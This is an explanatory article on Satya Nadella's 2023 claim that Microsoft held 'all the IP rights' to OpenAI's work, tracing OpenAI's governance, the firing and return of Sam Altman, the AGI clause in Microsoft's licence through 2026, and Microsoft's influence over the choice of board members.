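# Nadella's "we have all the IP rights" remark and who controls OpenAI's path to AGI

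## What Nadella said, and who governed OpenAI at the time

On 20 November 2023 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told the journalist Kara Swisher in an interview for her podcast, On With Kara Swisher, that his company could continue its work in artificial intelligence even if OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disappeared. "We have all the IP [intellectual property] rights and all the capability," he said. Three days earlier the board of the charity that governed OpenAI had fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI's business and learned of the firing only minutes beforehand. New York Magazine published an edited transcript of the interview.

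The remark is disputed because of what OpenAI had promised about its governance. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's board was supposed to be able to overrule investors, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. Critics argued that these safeguards were ineffective if Microsoft had all it needed anyway.

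Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, cited the remark in a lawsuit. Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft and wrote that Nadella had boasted that it "would not matter" if OpenAI disappeared. The words "would not matter" are Musk's. Nadella's own sentence began "If OpenAI disappeared tomorrow" and continued that he did not want any customer to worry about it. The complaint keeps that opening but leaves out the part about customers, and it puts the line about IP rights after the opening, though in the interview that line came just before. Outlook Business' *Satya Nadella's Statement On OpenAI's Importance Ignites Debate on Social Media* describes an argument on X over a screenshot with much the same wording as Musk's paraphrase. Nadella testified in 2026 that he had been telling customers "they can count on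 us", The American Bazaar reported.

### A charity with a business underneath

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, more than they expected to raise as a charity. OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit.

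The cap probably didn't restrain anyone much. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in an internal email in July 2019 that it was larger than the value of most public companies. "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic," she wrote. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, found the email among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit.

The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's for-profit company, and every investor signed an agreement accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI later added more legal entities, but the chain of command stayed the same. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing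 It Matters*, until October 2025 the nonprofit owned and controlled a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the business in which Microsoft held a minority economic interest.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). In return it got a licence to OpenAI's technology, a share of the profits and a very large customer for Azure, its cloud computing business, but no seat on the board. A governance specialist at New York University told Fortune (2023) that it was unusual for people providing that much capital to have no say in, or oversight of, how it was used.

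"No voice" is a slight exaggeration. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, also among GeekWire's documents, gave investors a say over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it, so it could block them. But Microsoft could not appoint a director, and the board soon dismissed the chief executive without needing its consent.

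### 17 to 22 November 2023

On the evening of Thursday 16 November the directors told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that they were going to fire Altman. They did so around noon in California the next day and made Murati interim chief executive. She called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. The board's announcement, OpenAI (2023), said it removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four directors who fired him were Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned within hours.

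That same Friday, Nadella (2023) said in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that the company had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need to deliver on our innovation agenda". He later told Swisher substantially the same thing in more vivid language.

Altman's allies tried and failed to get him reinstated over the weekend. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. By Monday, when Nadella gave the interview, nearly 600 OpenAI employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Talks went on through Tuesday and ended with Altman's return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Accounts of the date differ because the news broke late in the evening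 in California. DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) dates the announcement to Wednesday 22 November. Gordon's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) was published at 1:51 that morning, New York time, when it was still Tuesday on the west coast.

Nadella therefore spoke when, as far as anyone knew, Altman was joining Microsoft and most of OpenAI's staff might follow. Two days later, neither he nor they were going to Microsoft.

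### The interview

Intelligencer, New York Magazine's news site, published the transcript, *Satya Nadella on Hiring the Most Powerful Man in AI*, on 21 November 2023, according to a library record. The conversation took place on the 20th, since Nadella says he met Shear for the first time "last night". The magazine edited the text for length and clarity, so the wording differs slightly from the podcast. When Musk's lawyer put the quotation to Nadella in court in 2026, it read "above them and around them" rather than the magazine's "above them, around them", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*, but the meaning is the same.

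Swisher first asked Nadella whether the board had consulted him, and he said it had not. He explained that Microsoft worked with Altman, the management and the for-profit company, and "we didn't have any relationship with the nonprofit board". D'Angelo was the only director he knew. Nadella thought a partner deserved to be consulted on big decisions, and added that OpenAI would not exist without Microsoft's backing.

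Nadella made the famous remark in his next answer, about the weekend's negotiations. He said he had told OpenAI that he would be happy to see Altman return if that was what it chose, because he did not want the team to splinter. He added that Microsoft was in any case confident in its own ability, and that it had all the IP rights and all the capability. Customers should not worry, he said, because Microsoft had the rights to continue the innovation, "not just to serve the product", and could do by itself what the two companies had been doing together. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said, ending the list with "everything".

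The four assets were not equally secure. The clearest description of the rights from that week is in Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, where the analyst Ben Thompson wrote that Microsoft had a perpetual licence to all of OpenAI's IP short of AGI, including source code and model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights, the code and enough computers can run it. Microsoft controlled the compute, since OpenAI's models ran in Microsoft's data centres. Nadella did not explain which data he meant.

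Nadella's claim about "people" is the hardest to assess. Microsoft had plenty of researchers, and Nadella mentioned the many Microsoft engineers who had been working with OpenAI on the Friday. But he said this a day after announcing that Altman and Brockman would join him "together with colleagues", and Thompson thought the real question was whether Microsoft would have the staff to exploit the IP it had licensed. Nadella may have been counting OpenAI's researchers, who in the end stayed at OpenAI.

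Swisher then brought up the $13 billion. Nadella replied that it gave Microsoft "significant rights" and that the arrangement was not hands-off: "We are in there. We are below them, above them, around them." In his next sentence, he said that Microsoft did the kernel optimizations (tuning the low-level routines that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips), built tools and built the infrastructure. He had given almost the same list on television that day. When CNBC (2023) asked whether the crisis would leave Microsoft with more leverage, he said that he did not think of it as leverage and described optimizations "underneath", infrastructure, and tools and products built "around" OpenAI's work. Taken together, the two interviews are most naturally read as describing engineering work. There are still some grounds for suspecting that he also meant control, since Swisher had asked about an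 investment, his answer opened with rights, and on CNBC he also spoke of "all of the dependency OpenAI has on Microsoft". Over the course of its three deals, Microsoft also gained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, according to trial testimony in the Piedmont Exedra.

Nadella mentions customers repeatedly in the interview. Later on, he told Swisher that the "key thing" for them to know was that Microsoft could keep innovating "without a blip" even if everything disappeared, because it was not "single-threaded", meaning dependent on one supplier. He had commercial reasons to repeat this. Microsoft had made more than 100 product announcements at its Ignite conference in the week of the firing, many companies were buying AI services that ran on OpenAI's models, and Amazon's cloud division was due to hold its own conference a week later. CNBC's interviewer told him that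 rivals saw Microsoft as vulnerable. A chief executive in that position will say as strongly as he can that supply is safe, which makes Nadella's account of his motive believable. It does not settle whether his statements were accurate, which depends on whether Microsoft really had the rights and the staff.

### Partner or overseer

Nadella's remarks about who should run OpenAI were mixed. For much of the interview he sounds like an outsider. He said that he was not part of the board, that boards had to do "what they have to do", and that whether the directors stayed was "not my decision". He also said he had been comfortable working with OpenAI under its existing board and would be happy to continue.

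But Swisher also asked Nadella whether he was open to Altman going back, with more of a Microsoft presence on the board. He answered that Microsoft would never again let itself be surprised like this and would take care of "all of the governance issues". He then said "we have all the rights, so therefore we will make sure" that "the governance gets fixed", which is the hardest passage to reconcile with reading the interview as only customer relations. He would not commit to either a board seat or an observer. In another interview that Monday, he told CNBC that something had to change around the governance. *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023) quotes him telling Bloomberg the same day that Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes".

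The "therefore" does not hold as a point of law, because a licence to use a company's technology carries no power to choose its directors. It is reasonable as a point about bargaining, since a partner that can leave and keep using the technology is in a good position to ask for changes. Read that way, Nadella was claiming influence over OpenAI's decisions while conceding that a board he hardly knew had control, meaning the power to make them.

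### Three claims in one remark

People cite the remark in support of three different claims, and the evidence for each is different.

Nadella plainly meant that Microsoft could have kept offering its existing products, such as the Copilot assistants built on OpenAI's models. This is the easiest of his claims to believe. If Thompson described the licence correctly, Microsoft already had what it needed to run the current models on its own machines, and its engineers knew how to do it.

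Nadella almost certainly also meant that Microsoft could have built the next generation of models alone, since he said "not just to serve the product". This claim has less support. When he listed Microsoft's strengths for CNBC that day, he named a leading large model that it had "with OpenAI" and a small model of its own. GeekWire reported from the trial in 2026 that he testified Microsoft had been outsourcing much of the core IP development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", and that it could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and a second for itself. He also said he had wanted Microsoft to keep building up its own knowledge in the meantime, so the dependency was not total. But having rights to the results of OpenAI's research did not give Microsoft the team that could produce the next ones, and in November 2023 that team was deciding where to work.

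The last claim, Musk's, is that Microsoft could decide what OpenAI did. Nadella never said so, and neither of the other claims implies it. A company may be able to replace a supplier overnight without having any say in whom the supplier hires or what it builds. Formally, Microsoft could only block a short list of major decisions at OpenAI, and it had no say in Altman's firing.

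## Microsoft's licence and the exclusion for AGI, 2019 to 2026

How much Microsoft could have done without OpenAI in November 2023 depended on a contract that the companies had not published. A lawsuit, press reports and the companies' announcements have since revealed parts of it. Microsoft's licence started small and grew with each investment, while the exclusion for AGI became harder to trigger and then covered less and less.

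### What Microsoft could use

When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it intended to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

The contract behind the announcement was narrow. Microsoft would build a supercomputer for OpenAI and be its only cloud supplier. In return, it got the exclusive right to commercialize one OpenAI model for one year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source. These terms appear in a January 2026 court order in Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, available on FindLaw.

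The companies amended the contract in March 2021 and January 2023, each time alongside a new investment and each time expanding Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's IP. The court did not specify the new rights. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, whereas Ben Thompson of Stratechery had described a perpetual licence to everything short of AGI. Both could be right if the contract covered whatever OpenAI developed up to 2030 and let Microsoft keep what it had already received, but neither company has published the clause. In any case, by 2023 OpenAI probably no longer had the option that Brockman described.

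OpenAI's website stated in 2023 that AGI was excluded from its IP licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft, "which only apply to pre-AGI technology" (Fanatical Futurist, 2023). CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quoted another sentence from the site, "the board determines when we've attained AGI". OpenAI has since dropped both sentences from *Our structure*, its governance page. The commentator M.G. Siegler wrote that the board had to decide when AGI had been attained "in consultation with Microsoft", but he gave no source, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide.

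According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

### What counted as AGI

The 2019 contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported the wording after the 36-page contract became a trial exhibit. The definition is open to dispute. A column in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, asked whether anyone could compare a system with human workers without deploying it in the real world, and noted that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define.

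In December 2024 The Information reported that, under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Documents OpenAI had given investors put those profits at about $100 billion.

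Headlines such as Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* simplified this in two ways. First, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the contract kept the older definition and added the financial condition, so a system would have had to meet both. Second, the reported wording requires only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI would not have had to earn $100 billion first. It is unclear how anyone would have established that ability.

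The $100 billion figure makes more sense as protection for investors than as a measure of intelligence. The court order lists the maximum Microsoft could receive on each investment: $20 billion for 2019, $12 billion for 2021 and an initial $60 billion for 2023. These add up to $92 billion, so Microsoft's returns may account for most of the $100 billion. If so, Microsoft would have kept its licence until OpenAI had something valuable enough to pay it in full.

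Neither company has published the $100 billion test, so the evidence for it is one outlet's account of investor documents. In a joint statement of February 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies confirmed that a "contractual definition of AGI" existed but did not say what it was.

A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not, according to The Decoder. That would have left no exclusion until 2030. The claim seems doubtful, because it is hard to reconcile with the same outlet's report that a board decision on AGI was the "only risk" to Microsoft's access and with Fortune's report that Microsoft was worried about OpenAI declaring AGI too early.

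### The bar on Microsoft's own AGI research

Nadella did not tell Swisher that Microsoft had also accepted a restriction on its own research. The restriction became public in October 2025, when the companies signed a new agreement and OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties".

The word "now" implied that Microsoft could not do so before, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, soon confirmed this. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the contract already barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research when Suleyman joined in March 2024. The contract also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train any one model, which Suleyman called "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. Bloomberg's *Microsoft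 to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) also reported that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI. According to Windows Report's *Mustafa Suleyman Says Microsoft Now Free to Chase AGI*, the bar was due to last until 2030 and had limited Microsoft to smaller models and post-training (refining a model after its main training run).

The date the bar took effect is not public. It was in force four months after Nadella's interview, and the court order mentions no amendment to the contract between January 2023 and March 2024. So it probably applied when he spoke, though the companies could have agreed to it separately.

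If it did apply, Nadella overstated his case. Microsoft could run and refine GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, but it could train new models only below the cap. The size of the cap is unknown, but each generation of large language models had needed far more computing power than the last, so a low cap would have ruled out a successor to GPT-4.

Altman and Brockman were supposed to lead a research team at Microsoft, which had promised not to do AGI research. OpenAI still existed and could have held Microsoft to that promise. Nadella was talking about a different situation, in which OpenAI had disappeared. Whether the promise would have lapsed in that case depends on unpublished terms and on who would have taken over OpenAI's contracts.

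### If the board had tried to cut Microsoft off

Suppose that on 20 November 2023, the day of the interview, OpenAI's board had decided to deprive Microsoft of its technology.

OpenAI's board could not have taken back GPT-4 by a vote, the way it could dismiss a chief executive. Microsoft had a signed licence to the model and, if Thompson was right, to its weights and source code. To cancel that licence, the directors would have needed to show either that Microsoft had broken the agreement or that GPT-4 was AGI.

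OpenAI's published statement gave the board the right to declare AGI, but a declaration about GPT-4 would have been very hard to defend, and Microsoft would have had good grounds to sue. Under the 2019 definition, the directors would have had to argue that GPT-4 outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. The model could not do most jobs unaided, although Musk later argued that it was AGI. Under the reported 2023 test, the directors would also have had to show that GPT-4 could generate about $100 billion in profits. OpenAI was losing money at the time, and a year later it projected revenue of only $4 billion for 2024, according to Slashdot.

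Even if OpenAI had successfully declared AGI, Microsoft might not have lost much. OpenAI's statement excluded "such a system" from the licence, meaning the AGI itself, so Microsoft would presumably have kept every earlier model. Willison describes the clause more broadly, as one that would have made Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void". OpenAI's wording supports the narrower reading, though the contract may have excluded more than the website indicated.

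The board had much more power over models that OpenAI had not yet built. It could have ordered the company to stop work on GPT-4's successor without making any finding about AGI, and Microsoft would then have had nothing new to license. If OpenAI built the next model and it fell short of AGI, Microsoft would almost certainly have had rights to it. Until the board had a credible claim to AGI, it could therefore keep future technology from Microsoft only by stopping OpenAI from developing it.

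### Whether the exclusion was hollow

As worded, the exclusion applied only to future systems. OpenAI had said since 2019 that it would license pre-AGI technology to Microsoft, and GPT-4 was pre-AGI technology on any ordinary reading. Microsoft's rights to GPT-4 were therefore no sign that the exclusion had failed, although critics took Nadella's remark as proof that it protected nothing because Microsoft already had everything.

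But the reply doesn't account for the fact that AI research is cumulative. A company with the weights, code and methods of the last model before AGI would have much of what it needed to build AGI itself, so the exclusion alone would probably have delayed Microsoft rather than stopped it. The bar on Microsoft's own AGI research addressed this problem until 2030. Critics in 2023 did not know about the bar, so the arrangement was stronger in this respect than they thought.

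In another respect, the reported $100 billion test weakened the exclusion, because it made a clause meant to keep AGI out of commercial hands depend on commercial success. A system could outperform humans at most work, and so meet the charter's definition of AGI, but be too expensive to run or face too much competition to generate profits on that scale. Microsoft would still have had rights to it. The criticism that the exclusion was hollow is therefore much more persuasive against the 2023 contract, as reported, than against the 2019 one.

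The exclusion still had some value. Fortune reported that people saw OpenAI's power to declare AGI as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that the arrangement had raised tensions between the companies. In 2025 Microsoft negotiated for rights that would survive AGI, which it would have had little reason to do if the exclusion had been worthless.

### The agreements of October 2025 and April 2026

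Those negotiations removed most of the exclusion. Under the agreement that OpenAI announced on 28 October 2025, Microsoft's rights to models and products last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not explain what the guardrails were. It kept the power to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel now had to verify the declaration. In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the panel's members or give a test for them to apply.

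Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's IP and API (the service through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models) were still exclusive only until AGI. If the panel verified AGI, OpenAI's revenue-share payments would stop and Microsoft would lose its rights to research IP, the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop models. Those research rights would expire at the end of 2030 even if the panel had not verified AGI by then.

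Research IP includes models meant only for internal use or research. It otherwise excludes model architecture, weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft keeps its rights to those. The most natural reading is that OpenAI could still have withheld an AGI from Microsoft, but only if the panel had verified it and OpenAI used it purely in-house. If OpenAI sold it as a product, Microsoft's licence would have covered it.

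The same agreement lifted the bar on Microsoft's AGI research. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the resulting models would be subject to limits on computing power. OpenAI said these limits were significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that their IP relationship was unchanged and that Microsoft kept its exclusive licence. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to an undisclosed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) puts these payments at 20% of revenue.

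That phrase covers only payments. Willison took it to mean that the AGI clause was dead, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are clearly right about the payments, and AGI cannot end an exclusivity that is already over. But OpenAI did not say what had become of research IP or the expert panel. If the October terms on research IP still apply, a verified declaration of AGI before the end of 2030 would end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods and internal models.

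The table shows what would end each of Microsoft's rights under the successive terms.

| Microsoft's right | Before October 2025 | Agreement of 28 October 2025 | Agreement of 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | AGI, as declared by OpenAI's board; otherwise 2030, according to press reports | End of 2032, with or without AGI | End of 2032 |
| Research IP | No separate end date known | AGI verified by the panel, or the end of 2030 if sooner | Not announced |
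| Exclusivity | One year for a single model in the 2019 contract; later AGI, as the 2025 announcement implies | AGI | Already ended |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Probably AGI, which OpenAI excluded from all "commercial terms" | AGI verified by the panel | End of 2030, or the total cap if sooner |

Nadella described the rights on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, while the October terms were in force. The other interviewer, Dylan Patel, asked how much access Microsoft had to OpenAI's programme for designing its own chips. "All of it," Nadella replied, and he agreed that consumer hardware was the only IP Microsoft did not have. This is consistent with the published terms on what the licence covered, but he did not mention that the rights to research IP would expire no later than the end of 2030.

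Earlier in the conversation, Dwarkesh Patel had questioned what the rights were worth. He pointed out that Microsoft's latest in-house model ranked 36th on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, even though Microsoft could in theory copy OpenAI's code or train its own models on the outputs of OpenAI's. Nadella did not dispute that description of the rights, but said he did not want to spend computing power on duplicating the GPT models, which Microsoft would keep using for the next seven years. He also said that the new agreement let Microsoft be "very, very clear" about building a world-class superintelligence team. He described that team as "beginning to be assembled", two years after telling Swisher that Microsoft had the people.

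## Who could decide OpenAI's course: board, staff and Microsoft

The licence gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology, but the nonprofit's board decided who ran OpenAI. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 without consulting Microsoft, and nobody had the legal power to overrule it. Less than a week later, it voted to take him back. Its powers had not changed, but by then Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's staff.

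### Why the dismissal did not hold

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, resigned the same day as Brockman. Over the weekend Microsoft's Kevin Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign too. Resigning would normally have been expensive for these employees, because many had been promised OpenAI equity that had not yet vested.

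Microsoft prepared to make up the loss. On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea, and that evening he forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith wrote that Microsoft had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". GeekWire found these messages among the court exhibits.

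Accounts differ on how much absorbing the team would have cost Microsoft. GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity, and that Nadella confirmed this in a deposition. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) attributes the same estimate to one of OpenAI's co-founders. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion. By either figure, Microsoft was ready to spend about twice what it had committed to OpenAI since 2019.

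The employees' letter followed Nadella's announcement that he was hiring Altman and Brockman. As the talks went on, the number of employees who had signed rose from nearly 600 to more than 700, out of about 770.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said it made the threat to leave much more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Toner had lost, so she had some reason to stress outside pressure, but Ilya Sutskever's account is similar. He had also voted to fire Altman, and he testified that he reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He called the reversal "a Hail Mary," according to the Piedmont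 Exedra.

If the directors had refused to take Altman back, they would have governed a company with few staff, while the people who built its models continued their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have preferred to reinstate him.

Computing made it harder for the board to start again with new researchers. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, has since written that the company then "relied on a single compute provider", which was Microsoft. If Microsoft had hired the existing researchers, their replacements would still have had to train OpenAI's next models on Microsoft's machines. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents and does not report any threat by Microsoft to cut off OpenAI's computing. The threatened departures probably put enough pressure on the board without one.

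Nadella described the offer as defensive. He said in his deposition that hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been for everyone to leave for a competitor. At trial he said he wanted "to hang on to the band", Courthouse News reported. His motive is believable, since Microsoft needed those researchers somewhere it could use their work, but the offer still weakened the board.

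### Altman's return and the new directors

Witnesses gave different accounts of Nadella's position on Altman's return. Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who fired Altman, said in a videotaped deposition that, as far as she could recall, "Satya wanted to restore things to as they had been", and that the directors did not think this was right. Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial* reproduces CNBC's report of both. The accounts are compatible, because McCauley described what Nadella wanted and Nadella denied making a demand, though the difference may not have mattered much to a board facing the loss of its workforce.

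The evidence about the new directors is better because Microsoft's executives discussed them by text message. On Tuesday 21 November Altman, who was still negotiating his return, asked Nadella and Scott for their views on possible board members, and Nadella added Smith to the thread. The court first released the messages with the candidates' names blacked out, then revealed the names when Nadella testified in May 2026.

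Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, according to GeekWire. He suggested Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out the Amazon connection. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board in March 2024.

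Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, told reporters that Nadella had confirmed he was the one "to personally vet and approve" the nonprofit's new directors. Toberoff said a for-profit corporation had in effect chosen them. Nadella testified that Altman's side had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored him. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the nonprofit, said that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one.

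The messages suggest that Microsoft influenced the choice of directors but did not control it. Its executives put forward about a dozen names, and only Desmond-Hellmann became a director. Smith called Larry Summers "so mercurial" and "too risky", yet Summers got a seat. But Altman asked the three executives whether they could "live with" his proposal, and Nadella responded by asking to call Summers that night. Greene did not join after Microsoft objected, though it is not clear that the objection was the reason. GeekWire called the exchange "closer to a shadow veto", which seems about right for Greene but too strong for the rest.

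Microsoft's criteria for board candidates are more troubling than the number of successful objections. It judged candidates for a charity's board partly by whether they had worked for its rivals. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". Of the four directors who had fired Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

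Microsoft also got an observer seat on OpenAI's board. Reuters' *Microsoft to take non-voting, observer position on OpenAI's board* (2023) explains that Microsoft's representative could attend meetings and see confidential information, but could not vote on matters such as the choice of directors. The seat would have made another surprise like Altman's firing less likely.

Microsoft gave up its observer role on OpenAI's board in July 2024. It told OpenAI in a letter that "we no longer believe our limited role as an observer is necessary", but Redmond Channel Partner's *Antitrust Worries Pull Microsoft from OpenAI's Board* (2024) described the move as probably meant to placate competition regulators. Fortune's *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI* (2024) also linked it to growing regulatory pressure.

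### Had Microsoft acquired OpenAI for nothing?

In a Stratechery article that week, Ben Thompson argued that Microsoft had in effect acquired OpenAI for nothing, because it already had the licence and the computers and was about to get the staff. Swisher put a version of this argument to Nadella in the interview.

The argument made sense on the Monday, but it understated the price. Microsoft had already committed $13 billion, and matching the employees' equity would have cost about twice as much again. The argument also assumed that the staff would join Microsoft. After Altman returned to OpenAI, Microsoft had the same licence, minority interest and supplier as before.

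In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. IBM had built its personal computer in the 1980s around an operating system from Microsoft, then a small company, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. Musk's lawyer produced the email at the trial, GeekWire reported. In the testimony where he spoke of a "massive dependency", Nadella also called the investment a "one-way door" because it diverted scarce computing power from Microsoft's own AI teams.

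Microsoft still depends on OpenAI, though now more as a customer of Microsoft's. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, according to a Microsoft filing quoted by Where's Your Ed At, a technology newsletter. Bloomberg estimated that this was about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, which it put at roughly $34 billion for the year. It based that total on the annualised figure Microsoft gave for its AI business in the spring ($37 billion, up 123% in a year) and assumed that growth had continued at the same rate.

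OpenAI pays Microsoft this money for computing power and model development costs, and as a share of its revenue, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent*. The 70% therefore doesn't measure how many of Microsoft's products run on OpenAI's models. Microsoft has more alternatives to those models than it did in 2023. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*, Microsoft has invested $5 billion in OpenAI's rival Anthropic and offers models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and others, as well as its own, in its GitHub Copilot coding assistant.

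### What Microsoft could have built without OpenAI's staff

Nadella's claim to Swisher was hardest to defend in the case he feared most, where OpenAI collapsed and its researchers went to Google, Musk's xAI or a new company of their own. Microsoft would still have had GPT-4, its own researchers and its data centres.

Microsoft's later record suggests that it would have been slow to build a successor to GPT-4. Its in-house model ranked 36th in November 2025, but that is weak evidence of Microsoft's ability, because its contract with OpenAI had capped its training runs until October. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would have had a strong reason to build a successor, and the cap might no longer have applied.

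Microsoft moved faster once the restriction ended. By May 2026 it had launched three in-house models that competed with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’*. In June, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described it as building its own frontier models. Microsoft therefore probably could have built a successor in 2023, but later than OpenAI would have, and while its competitors employed the people who knew how. It is hard to see how it could have done so "without a blip", as Nadella told Swisher it could.

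### Who controls OpenAI since October 2025

Microsoft had more power over OpenAI's legal structure than over its management. Under the 2019 agreement, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. A financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025, so a refusal would have put that money at risk.

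Microsoft's Michael Wetter, who works on its corporate deals, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that its approval rights covered the conversion. Being able to block the conversion probably helped Microsoft negotiate its terms. Morgan Stanley, for Microsoft, estimated OpenAI's value at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, for OpenAI, estimated it at $353 billion. The companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which new investment diluted to about 27%. The deal also gave Microsoft rights to models built after AGI.

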